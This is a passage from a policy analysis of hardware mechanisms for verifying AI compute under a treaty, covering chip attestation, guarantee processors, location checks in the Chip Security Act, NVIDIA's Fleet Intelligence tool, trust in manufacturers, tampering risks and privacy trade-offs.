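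*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports the team's estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the full system, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. Even if the companies had started the day the team published its estimate, the system would have become widespread between mid-2029 and early 2032.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, describes four uses for such hardware. Chips could produce trustworthy measurements of a job, such as its size or the data it used. Encrypted links between chips could help show how many were working together, and could limit that number if the law required it. Chips could report their location, or work only with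 a current licence.

The proposal closest to a complete monitor is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, from James Petrie and colleagues. It adds a second processor beside the AI chip, in a tamper-proof enclosure, and routes all of the chip's instructions and data through that processor. Ansari explains that this "guarantee processor" could count operations, hash the training data and keep records of both. Breaking into the enclosure would erase the secrets inside and could permanently disable the chip.

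A guarantee processor would account for everything its chip did, so it could support a claim that certain operations never took place, which an attestation of one program can't do by itself. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

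A separate design by Petrie spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Each block has an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the chip stops functioning properly if the allowance reaches zero. At 34% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A regulator that issued allowances of that size could cap each owner's computing, but the cap, like a billing record, would not show whether the chips were used for training or inference.

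Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use in April 2026, including these:

| Mechanism | Feasibility in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Currently deployable |
| Locating chips by signal delay, using software | Near-term |
| Attesting AI workloads to a standard suitable for regulators | Requires research and development |
| Counting operations on the chip, securely | Requires research and development |
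| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires research and development |
| Requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically | Speculative |
| Limiting the links between chips, in the chips themselves | Speculative |

Ansari based the ratings on published claims and did not test any hardware, but they show that a treaty would depend most on the mechanisms that are furthest from ready. Ansari also warns that these schemes are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that concentration may not last long enough to develop and deploy them.

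One proposed limit on links is also too loose to stop a run like Covenant-72B's. It would cap traffic outside an approved group of chips at 1 gigabyte per second, which is more than 100 times a typical home upload speed.

### What NVIDIA's chips support now

NVIDIA introduced this kind of protected processing, which it calls confidential computing, on the H100. According to Ansari, the chip stores secret keys in its fuses, uses secure boot, and produces attestation reports, which a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor checks. These reports cover the GPU's own firmware and settings, but the program that sends work to the GPU runs on the main processor, so a verifier interested in the workload needs evidence about both.

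Ansari identifies scale as the main limitation, because the sources behind the taxonomy found no support for jobs that span several GPUs. When NVIDIA announced its newer Vera Rubin rack system in January 2026, it said that confidential computing would cover all 72 GPUs in the rack. A job on tens of thousands of chips would still fill hundreds of racks, and the verifier would have to know how they were connected.

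The H100 also has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter but the weakest against a hostile operator, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and the chip's firmware can access them. They might be good enough for a cooperative cloud provider.

Confidential computing was developed for customers who did not want their cloud provider to see their data, so it can make a verifier's work harder. If a tenant's job runs in a protected environment, the provider can't read the code, and the tenant may be the only one receiving the attestation reports. A regulator could require providers to offer this protection only to tenants who also send the reports to the provider or an auditor.

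### Chip location in American law

Congress is closer to requiring evidence of where chips are than of what they compute. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill aims to stop exported AI chips from being diverted to China.

The most technical way to check a chip's location measures signal delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light,

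distance ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. As long as the secret key stays in the chip, slow networks can only make it seem farther away than it is. Most errors would therefore be false alarms about honest owners.

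Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need only several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million in total over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary in favour of the bill, says the method has worked in demonstrations on H100s. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait.

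In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's staff had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account.

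Under the version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, the Commerce Department could choose periodic on-site audits instead of a signal from the chip, and would have up to a year to impose whichever method it chose (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that owners could prepare for audits that come at predictable times. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason, and nothing in the quoted text would stop the department from doing the same.

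By July, congressional leaders were planning to attach the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which prompted China's embassy to warn of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed the measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law, but they had not by 4 December.

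### NVIDIA's location tool

NVIDIA already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that can check where chips are. When it presented the idea in December 2025, NVIDIA described the software as an optional way for data centres to keep their GPUs healthy and busy. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will continue to check sites in person. Voltgrid News adds that the company gave no start date for the requirement.

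That coverage is small compared with the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate. The tool estimates location from server telemetry and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It also cryptographically checks the GPU's integrity, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to a summary on daily.dev. H100s have attestation hardware, but this check does not cover them.

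Fleet Intelligence also collects readings such as power and temperature through a program on the operator's machines. In principle, a classifier could use these readings to identify workloads, but NVIDIA offers them for maintenance. A hostile operator might falsify them, and a valid integrity check on the GPU would not by itself authenticate everything the separate program sends.

A chip can also be where it should be while someone in another country uses it over the internet. The Commerce Department issued rules in November 2026 to prevent this. Martin reports that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Enforcing limits on remote use will depend on knowing the customer, because neither the chip's location nor the hash of its software identifies the remote user.

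### Control over other people's hardware

Attestation relies on the regulator having some control over the hardware, because the regulator must be able to demand signed reports, decide which software is acceptable and punish operators for missing reports. If the scheme also includes licences or off-switches, the regulator has a great deal of control. Attestation is therefore weak evidence that regulators can detect prohibited workloads on hardware they don't control, but good evidence that even limited control can help considerably with detection.

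Supporters of attestation can reply that the power to receive reports from a chip is much smaller than the power to disable it, and a chip could sign reports without giving outsiders any way to shut it down. The controls would also affect few people, since O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Doctorow's fear of computers that override their owners' commands is more serious for laptops than for these machines.

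The distinction between reporting and disabling has not settled the political argument. NVIDIA opposes such measures with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page for the bill, replies that the act explicitly forbids all three. The clause it quotes only stops anyone from reading the act as requiring such features. A ban on them would reassure foreign buyers more.

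If a treaty included an off-switch, Petrie and colleagues would require approval from all or a majority of a set of governments, so that no country could use it alone. Ansari thinks many states would find a switch controlled by one country unacceptable, and notes that nobody has designed the shared version in detail. Countries would also have to agree on what happens when one of them doesn't answer.

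Buyers may accept some control in return for access to chips. One of NVIDIA's partners in Malaysia told Martin that it would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped customers get approval to buy them. O'Gara and colleagues make the same argument about countries, suggesting that trustworthy reports could reduce the need for wider export bans. Buyers have this incentive only while they lack a good alternative supplier.

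### Trust in the chip maker

Every signature depends on the manufacturer, which creates or certifies the keys, signs the firmware and builds the program that makes the first measurement. A dishonest manufacturer could certify false reports. Manufacturers can also make mistakes, as NVIDIA did when it released a signed driver without its full mining limiter.

Trust is hardest to establish between rivals. In August 2025 China accused NVIDIA of putting backdoors in its chips (Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Whether or not the accusation was sincere, a Chinese operator would have reason to worry about a secret component under American influence, and the United States would have the same worry about reports from Chinese-made chips.

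Petrie and colleagues propose open-source designs for the guarantee processor, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, so that anyone can examine them. This would expose design flaws and make a deliberate backdoor harder to include. Publishing the design would not prove that a factory had built it as published, so rival states would still want to take apart randomly chosen chips.

### Attackers who hold the chip

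Researchers have broken several trusted execution environments by using physical access to the machines. Intel and AMD have responded that their server products are not designed to resist such attacks. That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider to keep its data center secure, but under a treaty, the party suspected of cheating may own the data center.

Software has also caused problems. Ansari calls Intel's SGX, an early and widely used trusted execution environment, a cautionary example because researchers repeatedly found new vulnerabilities in it. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with updates, after which the verifier should stop accepting reports from the old version. But if a cryptographic method built into the hardware becomes unsafe, the owner may have to replace the chip.

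O'Gara and colleagues want protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. Petrie and colleagues say that strong physical security could take several years to achieve. Ansari would settle for hardware that reveals tampering, even if it can't always prevent it, and compares this to nuclear inspectors' use of seals.

That lower standard may be enough for large runs, because inspectors can sample chips at random just as they sample records. Suppose an operator had to alter every chip used in a hidden run, and inspectors could always recognise an altered chip. If the run used 4,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, examining about 100 would give a 98% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Both assumptions favour the inspectors, and no public test has measured how often they would miss a skilled alteration.

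### Chips already sold

New security hardware does not help regulators monitor chips that left the factory without it, including those already unaccounted for. The CNAS timetable implies that chips without this hardware will stay in use for years after any new standard takes effect.

O'Gara and colleagues reply that some mechanisms need only new firmware or drivers, because recent chips already have secure boot and trusted execution environments. These mechanisms still depend on owners installing the update. A government could make future purchases or technical support conditional on installing it, but that would put little pressure on an owner who had obtained the chips illegally.

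Old chips also become a smaller share of the world's computing power as companies build new ones. If the total doubled every year, today's chips would provide a sixteenth of it after four years. This is reassuring only if dangerous models keep needing more computing power. If they need less, a stock of ageing chips could remain useful to someone with up-to-date methods.

### Harmless software that is not on the list

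A verifier that accepts only listed software will reject much harmless work. It will reject a scientist's new climate model along with a prohibited training program, because neither has an accepted hash. It will also reject ordinary updates until somebody approves them, which would burden a research laboratory far more than an inference site.

One answer is to apply strict lists only to large clusters that serve finished models, and let researchers run anything on clusters too small to exceed the compute threshold. This becomes less satisfactory as compute requirements fall, because the unrestricted clusters would have to keep shrinking.

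Another approach, roughly the one FlexHEG takes, is to attest to the meter rather than the job. The verifier approves the guarantee processor's software, which rarely changes, and the operator can run any program whose recorded behaviour stays within the rules. The difficulty then lies in the rules. A meter can easily apply a limit on operations, but to enforce a ban on training it would have to recognise training, which has proved difficult for classifiers. The guarantee processor would at least have access to the instructions and data, which a power probe does not.

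### What the verifier learns

How much privacy an operator gives up depends on what goes into the report and who receives it. A hash of an approved program reveals almost nothing new, since the verifier already has the program. A hash of the weights shows when a company changes its model, but doesn't reveal the weights themselves. Fleet Intelligence shares far more, because it streams readings to a service that NVIDIA runs.

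O'Gara and colleagues warn that carelessly designed mechanisms could leak trade secrets or give governments a new means of surveillance. They would have the hardware report only specified properties, such as the amount of computing, and let auditors test a model without access to its weights. Petrie and colleagues would record training data as hashes. But a person or trusted program must still examine the original data to find out whether it includes forbidden biological sequences, perhaps on a cluster that both sides trust.

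Approving software also reduces privacy. A reviewer has to read a program before putting it on the list, and a developer may not want a rival government's staff to see its serving code. The two sides could appoint a neutral reviewer or agree on open-source software. Inference may be the easier place to start, because open-source serving programs already exist and training code contains more of what companies regard as their competitive advantage.
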